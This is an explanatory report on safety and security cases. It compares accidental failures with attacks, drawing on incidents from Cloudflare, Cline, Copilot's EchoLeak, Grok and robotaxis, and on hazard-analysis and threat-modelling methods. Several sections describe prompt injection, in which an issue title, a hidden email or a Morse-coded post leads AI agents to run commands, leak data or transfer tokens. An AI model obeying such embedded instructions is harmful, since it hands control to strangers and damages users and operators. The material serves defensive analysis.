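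Cloudflare's traffic-routing software reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers got error pages. The company says that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its account must be incomplete. The larger file was the same kind of upstream change as the new pain scale on the hospital's referral form.

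For customers on an older version of the routing software, nothing crashed, but every request got a bot score of zero. Those with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. A crash is easier to notice, so a hospital would probably prefer a triage tool that stopped working to one that gave every scan the same score.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors appeared in customers' traffic. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so a file was bad only if the query that generated it ran on an updated part. If Cloudflare had updated half the cluster, each new file would have an even chance of being bad, and the network would fail for about ten minutes on average, recover for about ten, and fail again. Internal errors don't usually follow this pattern, but an attacker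 sending waves of traffic could produce a similar one.

The team had two other reasons to suspect an attack: Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks of this type, and its status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. Some of the team thought that someone might be targeting both, but the status page failure was a coincidence. Until 13:05 the engineers investigated what looked like high traffic and errors in one service, and tried measures such as limiting accounts. These measures might have helped against a flood of requests, but they couldn't repair the faulty file that had caused the outage.

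By 13:37, about two hours after the first automatic alarm, the team was confident that the file was responsible. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30, when most traffic began to flow normally again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. It harmed websites and the people trying to use them, and Cloudflare's account doesn't mention injuries.

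It isn't clear how much of the two hours was due to the suspicion of an attack, since the engineers might have been slow to find such an odd fault anyway. The incident does show why it is hard to separate ordinary change from attack completely. A document written beforehand can cover them in separate arguments, but the people who respond to a failure have to start before they know which one they are dealing with. They need a procedure that works for both, such as restoring the last version of everything that changed recently. That would have ended this outage without anyone knowing the cause.

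Security concerns also contributed to the size of the accident, which is a typical interaction risk. Cloudflare sends out the feature file every few minutes because bot operators change their tactics quickly. Engineers worried only about accidents would have sent each new file to a few machines first and waited, which would have limited the damage but given new bots a little more time.

Cloudflare's planned fixes included checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users, adding more switches for turning features off across the whole network, and reviewing how each part of the routing software behaves when something goes wrong. A safety case would have needed a test that gave the software a file that was too large, empty, or full of duplicates, and confirmed that it kept using the previous file. Any engineer could have run this test in an afternoon, but they would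 first have had to stop assuming that internally generated files were valid.

Security engineers have long worked without that assumption, and doing the same here would have prevented an accident. The size check doesn't depend on who made the file or why, so it could support both arguments. It would be much weaker evidence in a security case, though, because an attacker who could write to the feature file would presumably keep it under 200 features and change which features the model used.

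## Incidents caused by attack or by both

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack when there was none. The company behind Cline, an AI coding tool, made the opposite mistake in February 2026 when it told a security researcher that it had cancelled all its exposed credentials. Someone outside the company still had one that worked.

### An AI agent misled by a bug report

Anyone with an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, can report a problem with Cline by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers began sorting these issues with an AI agent that used Anthropic's model Claude. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent, and it could run commands. The title of an issue became part of the agent's instructions, so a stranger could put a command in the title and the agent might carry it out.

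Cline had limited the agent's permissions so that it could read the project's code and write on issues but not change the code. However, the agent shared temporary storage with the program that built Cline's nightly test versions and held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker who controlled the agent could use this storage to reach the credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases. The failed assumption was that an agent with few permissions could do little damage.

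In November 2025, GitHub had begun deleting old files from this kind of storage much sooner. This ordinary change removed an obstacle for attackers, as Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains. A security case that relied on the old behaviour would have been out of date.

Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January. Khan got no reply to the report or to several later messages except an automatic ticket number, and published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication. By then someone else had probably got in. *Clinejection* describes suspicious failures in the nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records an account that opened and closed a series of test issues on 31 January. If Cline had acted on the report within four weeks, it might have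 removed the agent before the attacker got in.

Cline then began revoking its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line version. Staff checked an npm page that showed no active credentials, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they still had valid credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February somebody used the exposed npm credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

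An outside company, StepSecurity, detected the release within 14 minutes, according to the times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. StepSecurity explains that one warning sign was that someone had published it by hand, without the usual record linking a release to its source code. Cline released a corrected version almost eight hours after the bad one.

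The release was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline called the added software, OpenClaw, benign and found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked. But OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and these users hadn't agreed to install it. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, when the same release could have carried a program that steals passwords.

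A security case would have needed a threat model in which the attacker writes the text that the agent reads, and a test of how far the agent's commands could reach. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent obeyed in every attempt. The case would also have needed evidence about Cline's staff. A test message to the company's security inbox would have been more informative than its certificate for SOC 2, an auditing standard for security controls. Khan points out that Cline advertised its SOC 2 compliance while nobody answered that inbox.

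Deleting the wrong credential was an accident. Staff could have caught the error by trying to publish a harmless package with the exposed credential and checking that npm rejected it.

### EchoLeak, which researchers found first

EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the same weakness but has no known victim. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, the answer could include an image link that carried the information to the attacker.

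*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that got past all of Copilot's existing defences, which included a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and browser rules about where content could come from. Evidence that each defence usually works would therefore have been weak support for a security case. The case needed a test in which someone tried to get through all the defences together.

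The company Aim Security discovered the flaw. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Both scores were based on an attacker needing no special access and no action by the user, so the difference probably comes from how each rated the consequences. Even for a well-studied flaw, a security case has to state which rating it uses and why.

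Criminals have since used this general method. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the person reading them and an AI assistant.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. It failed badly twice within two months, and xAI reported a different kind of cause each time.

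On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with users' questions. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users could see the results for a few hours.

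xAI wrongly assumed that nobody could change Grok's prompt without review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted its review process "was circumvented" and promised further checks on employees. The company also began to publish Grok's prompts, according to IT-Online. It should have doubted its assumption earlier, because it had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

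On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update to code upstream of the bot and said the language model wasn't at fault. According to xAI's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), outdated code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The failed assumption was that Grok's answers would stay acceptable if the model stayed the same. xAI froze the account that evening, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, and later removed the old code and reorganised the system.

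In both cases the harm was offensive or false material in front of a large audience. How far it influenced anyone is unknown.

The July explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published prompt a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk also said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easily manipulated, which suggests some users were provoking it. If so, an ordinary fault and a deliberate design choice had left Grok open to people who wanted it to misbehave.

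The May change is also hard to classify. It was deliberate, but xAI didn't explain the motive, and the person responsible may have seen it as correcting Grok. The EU AI Act's rule on attacks covers "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously include employees. Security teams normally plan for insiders, but a company that copied the Act's wording into its threat model could leave them out.

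One test could have supported the argument about both incidents. After each change, xAI could have put 200 questions to Grok and blocked the release if any answer was extremist or wildly off topic. If one answer in 50 was bad, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Questions about baseball might have been enough in May, but the July test would have needed conversations containing extremist posts, because the fault was in how Grok responded to them.

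But someone who avoided the review in May might have avoided the test too. An argument about that incident also needs evidence about access, such as a trial in which one employee, acting alone, tries to change the prompt and fails. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if Grok uses the published version, and it wouldn't have revealed the outdated code in July.

### Traffic cones and Morse code

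In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that they belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of the taxi services Waymo and Cruise. By September there had been dozens of these incidents, according to *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (Urban@UW, 2023).

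LAist reported that neither company answered questions about why the cones worked. A plausible reason is that the cars stop when something seems to be in the way, which is usually sensible. If so, the protesters used a safety measure against the cars, as the engineers in the Aurora test used a generator's protective relays against it. The operational profile would have been little help in predicting this, since cones rarely end up on bonnets by accident.

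This was an attack, although the protesters don't seem to have wanted anyone hurt. One organiser said the group thought it was "a funny image that could captivate people", according to KQED. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) divides failures into accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. The cones probably fit best under "intentional", which covers failures that are deliberate but not malicious.

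KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a robotaxi stopped by a cone can't move until a technician resets it, while Urban@UW says only that someone has to remove the cone. The cars also stalled when no one had interfered with them. In one post, the activist group jokingly thanked "Comrade Cruise" for trapping drivers when two cars stalled at opposite ends of a block.

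A safety case would therefore need evidence of how quickly the company can clear stopped cars, for both causes, but the numbers to plan for are different. Suppose technicians can clear two cars an hour and one car an hour stalls by itself, so they can keep up. On one night in July, four cyclists with cones reached their third car about 70 minutes after gathering, according to Mission Local (2023). If a similar group stopped three more cars an hour, four would need clearing each hour, and the number stuck would grow by two an hour. The group could also choose the streets where a blockage would matter most.

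In a later attack, in May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok to translate it. Grok reportedly put it into plain English. The translation included an instruction to Bankrbot, an automated service that can move cryptocurrency. Bankrbot followed the instruction and transferred tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that most of the money came back.

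According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok translated a message as a translator should, but another program treated the translation as an order. The same thing could happen by accident if somebody asked Grok to translate a message about a payment. Requiring a person to confirm every large transfer would address both attacks and accidents, without depending on recognising hidden commands. The security case would still need evidence that an attacker couldn't fake the confirmation or raise the limit. In this incident, the attacker had reportedly widened the wallet's transfer permissions first.

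Pranks can expose the same kind of weakness as harmful attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google has found web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, some telling the agent to tweet like a bird and others telling it to delete a user's files. If a company's agent follows the prank instruction, the company should reopen its security case even though no damage was done, because strangers can give the agent instructions.

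### Counting incidents by intent

A company deciding how much work to put into each kind of cause might check an incident database to see which is more common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has two sets of labels for intent, which lead to very different answers.

| Labels | Incidents | Unintentional or accidental | Intentional, deliberate or expected | Other or unclear |
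|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT categories, assigned by software | 988 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Older CSET categories, assigned by people | 100 | 72% | 4% | 24% |

The two sets cover different numbers of incidents, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Under the MIT categories, an incident is intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal. This includes scams run with an AI system that is working normally, and fraud and similar manipulation account for 193 of the 988 incidents. Attacks on AI systems belong under "Privacy & Security", which has only 76 incidents (8%), some of them ordinary privacy failures.

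The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines the older labels by whether the system behaved as the people responsible for it expected. If a doctored X-ray fooled a hospital's triage tool, the incident would count as an accident, because the hospital didn't expect the tool to be fooled.

The unintentional incidents also include systems that were biased from the start because of incomplete training data, which isn't ordinary change. People also disagree about individual incidents, such as the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Scott and Yampolskiy label accidental and Siva Kumar and colleagues classify as poisoning. Scott and Yampolskiy label the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices both accidental and malicious.

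The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses software to classify the database's reports, found that the share classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. The second share could fall even if AI systems failed in conditions such as fog as often as before, because fraud reports rose over the same years. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents.

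Incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while failures that have become routine attract less coverage. It suggests that underreporting probably has a much larger effect than public interest.

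Underreporting probably affects some causes more than others, which would distort their shares of recorded incidents. The victim of a voice-cloning scam usually finds out and may call a newspaper, while a patient whose sepsis was missed by a hospital's model may not know that the hospital had one. Suppose ordinary changes cause 900 failures and attacks cause 100, and the press covers 5% of the ordinary failures and 50% of the attacks. A database of press reports would then contain 45 ordinary failures and 50 attacks, making attacks look more common. Attacks that leave no trace, such as a backdoor that nobody has found, could bias the shares in the other direction.

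*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the counts are still a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Lower bounds help show that a problem exists, but a share calculated from two of them can be too high or too low. For a safety case, the individual reports are likely to be more useful than the percentages. For example, a company that reads about Cline can check whether strangers write any of the text its own agents read, and whether those agents share storage with a program that holds publishing credentials.

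## Finding possible causes: hazard analysis and threat modelling

A company can learn from attacks such as the one on Cline, but its safety case also has to cover causes that have never been publicly reported. Engineers look for these through hazard analysis and threat modelling. In hazard analysis, they search for ways a system could cause harm, usually assuming that nobody wants it to. In threat modelling, they look for ways somebody could attack the system.

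A car might set its cruising speed using a computer that combines speed-limit signs read by a camera with a map, updated over the internet, that gives the limit on every road. If the limit outside a school is 30 km/h and the car mistakes it for 80, it will need much more room to stop when a child steps out. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 57 metres instead of 13.

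### Hazard analysis under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the vehicle standard for dangers that arise even though no part is faulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises its steps. The team first writes down the conditions in which the car has to work, for example paved roads in one country, by day or night, in any weather except heavy snow. It then lists the hazards, such as driving far above the speed limit, and sets a criterion for how much risk may remain.

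Next the team asks what could go wrong with each function. The camera might not detect the sign. The model might misread the number, or respond to a sign meant for the exit lane. The computer might slow the car too late.

For each failure, the engineers look for a weakness in the design, called a functional insufficiency, and a triggering condition that exposes it. A model that has learned mostly from new signs has a functional insufficiency, and a sign whose red ring has faded to pink is a triggering condition. The engineers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, according to extracts from the standard in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). For instance, a driver might fix a phone holder in front of the camera. If the remaining risk is too high, the team improves the function or restricts its use.

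Engineers then turn the triggering conditions into tests. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they build concrete scenarios from these conditions and decide which vehicle responses count as a pass. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if it makes the system violate a safety constraint at any moment during the run. For the car, the constraint might be that g = limit + 5 − speed must never fall below zero. At 34 km/h past the school g is 1, and at 80 it is −45. The framework's simulator represents the layout of a scene, so it would probably be better at finding failures caused by a sign hidden behind a lorry than those caused by a faded sign.

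Some causes involve two vehicle standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense. Analysts should look for the foggy image first and then decide which standard applies.

### STPA

Analysing each function separately can miss accidents in which every part works. In some countries, lorries carry a sticker on the back showing their own speed limit. The camera could read the 80 on a lorry correctly and the computer could set the speed it received, but the car would still pass the school at 80.

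System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses accidents of this kind by treating safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses the method's handbook to set out its four steps. Analysts begin with losses, which are harms to anything the people involved value, and hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, a child's injury is a loss, and a car going far too fast is a hazard.

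Next, they draw the control structure. The computer controls the car's speed, and the camera and map supply the speed limit. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. The computer might fail to slow the car at the school, or speed it up there. It might also slow the car too late, or return to 80 before the school zone ends.

Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. The computer speeds up because its recorded speed limit is 80, which could have come from a faded sign, a sticker on a lorry or an old map. Because the method doesn't assume that a part has broken, it also suits systems made up largely of people and software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the danger that people lose control of advanced AI.

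### Threat modelling

A threat model starts with assets, the things worth protecting. For this car they include control of its speed, the model that reads road signs, and the cryptographic keys used to sign map updates. The team then lists possible attackers and their goals. A vandal may want to cause a crash, a resident may want traffic to slow down outside their house, and a competitor may want to copy the model.

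For cars, it is fairly easy to decide how much an attacker knows. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher point out that once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one, study it and practise on it. They therefore assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge when they analysed a research vehicle.

The team also lists the entry points. An attacker could change this car's speed through the sign itself, the camera, the internet connection, the garage's service port or the photographs used to train the model. The FDA advises makers of medical devices to consider the supply chain, maintenance and disposal as well, because a traditional safety assessment might overlook the risks that arise there. A scrapped car, for example, might still hold a key that the map server accepts.

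An attack tree shows how an attacker could combine the entry points. *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) explains that the attacker's goal goes at the top and the branches break it down into actions. The attacker must carry out all the actions joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR.

Suppose the car always obeys the lower of the camera's limit and the map's. An attacker who wants it to pass the school at 80 must defeat the camera AND the map. To defeat the camera, they could cover the sign OR alter it OR blind the lens. To defeat the map, they could break into the map server OR steal a signing key. But an attacker who wants a car on the motorway to slow suddenly to 30, so that the lorry behind runs into it, needs only a false sign OR a false map entry. The lower-limit rule makes speeding harder to cause and sudden slowing easier,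 and a team that drew only the tree for speeding would miss this.

Attack trees grow quickly. *strideSEA* (2025) organises them with STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats such as tampering, so a team that has written a branch about tampering with the map can reuse it for other assets. The team still has to revise the trees whenever the system changes.

### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Published catalogues help a team think of attacks it would have missed, though none can list every attack in advance. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Altering a speed-limit sign is an evasion attack on a trained model and violates the model's integrity. Adding mislabelled photographs of signs to the training data would be a poisoning attack.

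The taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, which can slow a model down. An engineer who thinks only about wrong answers could overlook these, but a correct reading is also dangerous if it arrives when the vehicle is already 100 metres past the sign. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets round a model's protections against harmful requests.

NIST's list excludes failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover a faded sign. It also excludes conventional attacks on the computers around a model, so it may omit a break-in at the map server, even though that is an attack and could make the car speed. A team that used the list as its entire threat model would protect the camera but leave the map unprotected.

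MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit research organisation, records what attackers do in practice. It groups their techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and includes case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) page lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* guide dates the current release to 27 May 2026, and EC-Council counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, the combined total has grown by about half since September 2025, so a threat model from that month already needs reviewing.

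ATLAS also labels techniques by the strength of the evidence behind them. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in research. The labels help a team decide what to examine first, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is. MITRE (2026) has developed code that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots, so that defenders can try the techniques on their own systems.

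### Realistic rules for attackers

A threat model can describe the right attacker but the wrong abilities. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this had happened across a field. Well over fifty papers had proposed or studied defences against doctored images under much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image x with its correct label y, and adds the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε.

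Gilmer and colleagues asked who would ever attack a real system under those rules. They proposed that researchers state whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, what the attacker knows, who moves first, whether the two sides play repeatedly, and what the attacker is free to submit. For each possibility of what the attacker may submit, they gave a real or plausible case.

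| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input, with obvious changes that keep its content | Cropping a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | An innocent-sounding voicemail that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the necessary content | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement |
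| Anything at all | A false face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how much the choice of rules matters. A defended model for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that made small changes to the image. When they altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit easy to read, the model's robustness fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle usually fooled the model, with a median of six tries.

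They thought the stop sign, the field's favourite example, was a poor one. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it instead of carefully computing a sticker. The bag works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The argument is convincing for most attackers, but not all. A pattern that only cars misread could stay up for months, whereas a road crew would soon replace a fallen sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. The subtle sticker probably belongs in the threat model for the speed-limit camera, but at a lower priority than the bag, the spray can and the home-made sign.

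An attacker could even look for an unaltered sign that the car already misreads, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test-set attack. The hazard analysts' list of triggering conditions would be very useful for finding such a sign, so the threat modellers should ask for it.

### STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec extends STPA to attacks. Analysts begin with the same losses, draw the same control structure and look for the same unsafe commands. They consider attackers only in the last step, when they ask why the computer might give an unsafe command. In the car's case, a single list of causes would include the faded sign, the lorry's sticker, an attacker altering the sign and an attacker changing the map.

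The best argument for this order is that a company controls its own design but not its attackers. In 2014 the German authorities reported that attackers had used a phishing email to break into a steel mill's network and made parts of its control system fail, so that the staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace. Altawairqi and Maarek analysed a similar furnace with STPA. One unsafe command they found lets in hot air while the cooling pump is off, and a software bug could cause that as easily as an intruder could. A mechanical valve that shuts off the hot air whenever the water stops would protect the furnace in either case, even if nobody had foreseen the intruder's method, as long as the intruder couldn't reach the valve.

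Supporters add that there are few unacceptable losses to list but endless possible threats, so a team that starts from threats can spend its whole budget on the wrong ones.

Critics reply that STPA-Sec considers attackers too late and in too little detail. Altawairqi and Maarek object that it doesn't treat intentional causes separately, although security depends on what an attacker intends and can do. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* says that the method neglects problems such as leaked data, which matter for security but not for safety. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations found when applying the method to a hybrid car's battery system. The method also relies on its users' existing knowledge of security, according to *SAMD* (2026), which examines the available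 software tools with AI medical devices in mind.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) provide some figures on the criticism in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*. After analysing ReVolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship, with STPA and STPA-Sec, they combined STPA-Sec with five other threat-modelling methods and counted what each one added.

| Method combined with STPA-Sec | Additional threats or vulnerabilities |
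|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business-process model | 1 |
| Model of social interactions | 0 |

Most of the five threats concerned missing encryption between the boat's components. Torkildson and colleagues had put stolen information on their list of losses, but their STPA-Sec analysis still missed these threats. The likely reason is that a control structure diagram shows who commands what, so a link that only carries data to a log looks unimportant.

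The same researchers found more risks when they analysed security before safety. This is weaker evidence, because they had already studied the boat once and might have found more on a second attempt in any order. They also studied only one small boat, and counting threats gives a trivial one the same weight as a deadly one. Still, STPA-Sec missed five threats on this simple vessel, which is enough to make it a doubtful replacement for threat modelling, though it may be useful for organising the work.

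### Five ways to get the speed limit wrong

The table compares the two methods on the speed-limit car. In the hypothetical change of sign design, the road authority replaces painted signs with electronic ones, whose lights flicker on camera.

| Cause | Hazard analysis | Threat model | Safeguard | Does it help against both ordinary change and attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded sign | Finds it | Misses it | Obey the lower of the camera's and map's limits | Yes |
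| Dirty lens | Finds it | Finds it only if somebody might smear the lens | Check picture quality and warn the driver | Yes, it can also detect tape or paint |
| New sign design | Finds it if the team asks what might change | Misses it | Get notice from the road authority and retrain the model | No |
| Altered sign | Finds visible damage, but probably not a subtle pattern | Finds it | Obey the lower limit | Yes, unless the alteration lowers the limit |
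| Tampered map feed | Finds a wrong map, but perhaps not a deliberate one | Finds it | Sign the map updates | Partly, since it catches corrupted files but not out-of-date maps |

Neither method alone reliably finds all five causes. STPA-Sec could in principle find them all if its users know how someone might tamper with a map. The new sign design is the easiest cause to overlook because nothing is wrong with the car, the weather or the sign. To find it, the team has to ask what might change on the roads in the next ten years, which a list of faults wouldn't prompt them to do.

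### What the two analyses can share

Both teams can start from the same list of losses, and the security team will add others, such as theft of the sign-reading model.

Hazard analysis and threat modelling can also share a model of the system. Torkildson and colleagues turned the boat's control structure into a data-flow diagram piece by piece, then added links that the control structure had left out, such as the 4G connection. Joining the finished analyses is harder. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a survey of models that combine safety and security, which found that none precisely represents how the two interact.

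Recording hardware and security causes together can also lead to one safeguard for both. For their research vehicle, Bloomfield and colleagues listed a cause of each kind under the same failure of the camera's data, and recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the picture good enough. This check would catch a loose cable or a crude attack. An intruder who replayed a clear recording might pass it, so the security team should still test the check separately.

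A shared fallback needs the most care. Suppose the speed-limit car passes 10,000 signs a year. The camera reads one limit in 1,000 too high and one in 1,000 too low. The map's limit is too high for one sign in 100 and too low for one in 100. With the camera alone, the car would speed ten times a year and slow down needlessly ten times. If it obeyed the lower of the camera's and the map's limits, and their errors were independent, it would speed once in ten years but slow down needlessly about 110 times a year.

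ISO 21448 allows a less demanding validation target when two diverse, independent sensors would both have to be wrong. That condition would not hold at roadworks, because the map won't show a temporary speed limit and the car would depend on the camera alone.

Unnecessary slowing can also cause crashes. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines a remotely driven car that brakes when it loses its connection, and finds a non-negligible chance that the vehicle behind will hit it. The paper argues that under ISO 21448, a fallback that can't deal safely with foreseeable situations is a flaw in the specification. Bloomfield and colleagues also treat too many emergency stops as a hazard, and note that an attacker could trigger one in the middle of a junction. The safety and security teams can rely on the same fallback only if both have tried to make it cause an accident.

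### What they cannot share

How well the manufacturer should protect the map's signing keys depends on how skilled, patient and well funded the attackers are. The manufacturer can't learn this from years of driving data, and doesn't need to assess anything like it for ordinary changes such as a faded sign.

Frequency estimates don't carry over from hazard analysis to threat modelling either. If 2% of the 10,000 signs are faded and the camera misreads 1% of those, faded signs will cause two errors a year. A survey of the roads could check both percentages, but it would be little help in predicting how many signs people will alter next year. *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and argues that probability is the wrong concept for security.

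Yet a manufacturer sometimes has to compare the two kinds of cause. Suppose one sign-reading model reads 99% of ordinary signs and 10% of altered ones correctly, while a hardened model reads 96% and 50% correctly. If a share p of signs is altered, the first model's percentage accuracy is 99(1 − p) + 10p and the second's is 96(1 − p) + 50p, so the hardened model is more accurate only if p is above about 7%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of image classifiers with almost the same break-even point, 7.1%.

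Vandals are very unlikely to alter 7% of a country's speed-limit signs, so by this calculation the manufacturer should choose the ordinary model. But the calculation counts every sign equally, and an attacker could choose a sign where a misreading would be especially dangerous, such as the one outside the school.

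## What test results say about future failures

After engineers list the possible causes of harm, they still have to show that failures will be rare enough. Much of their evidence comes from tests and records of past use, but the claim is about inputs the system hasn't received yet. How well the evidence supports the claim depends on how much the new inputs differ from the earlier ones, and on whether someone is choosing them to cause a failure.

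### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to block dangerous prescriptions. The hospital tests the tool on 30,000 prescriptions drawn at random from last year's records, and pharmacists review every result. The tool fails if it passes a prescription that a pharmacist would have blocked. The pharmacists find no failures.

The checker could still have a small probability p of failing on a random prescription. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from the standard formula: if inputs arrive at random according to a fixed operational profile, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, the hospital finds the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

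(1 − p)^30,000 = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30,000p is about 3, and p is about 1 in 10,000. If the true probability were any higher, 30,000 tests without a failure would be less than 5% likely. Whenever there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

The formula assumes independent tests. If the sample contained ten copies of each of 3,000 repeat prescriptions, the hospital would have only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound would rise to 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

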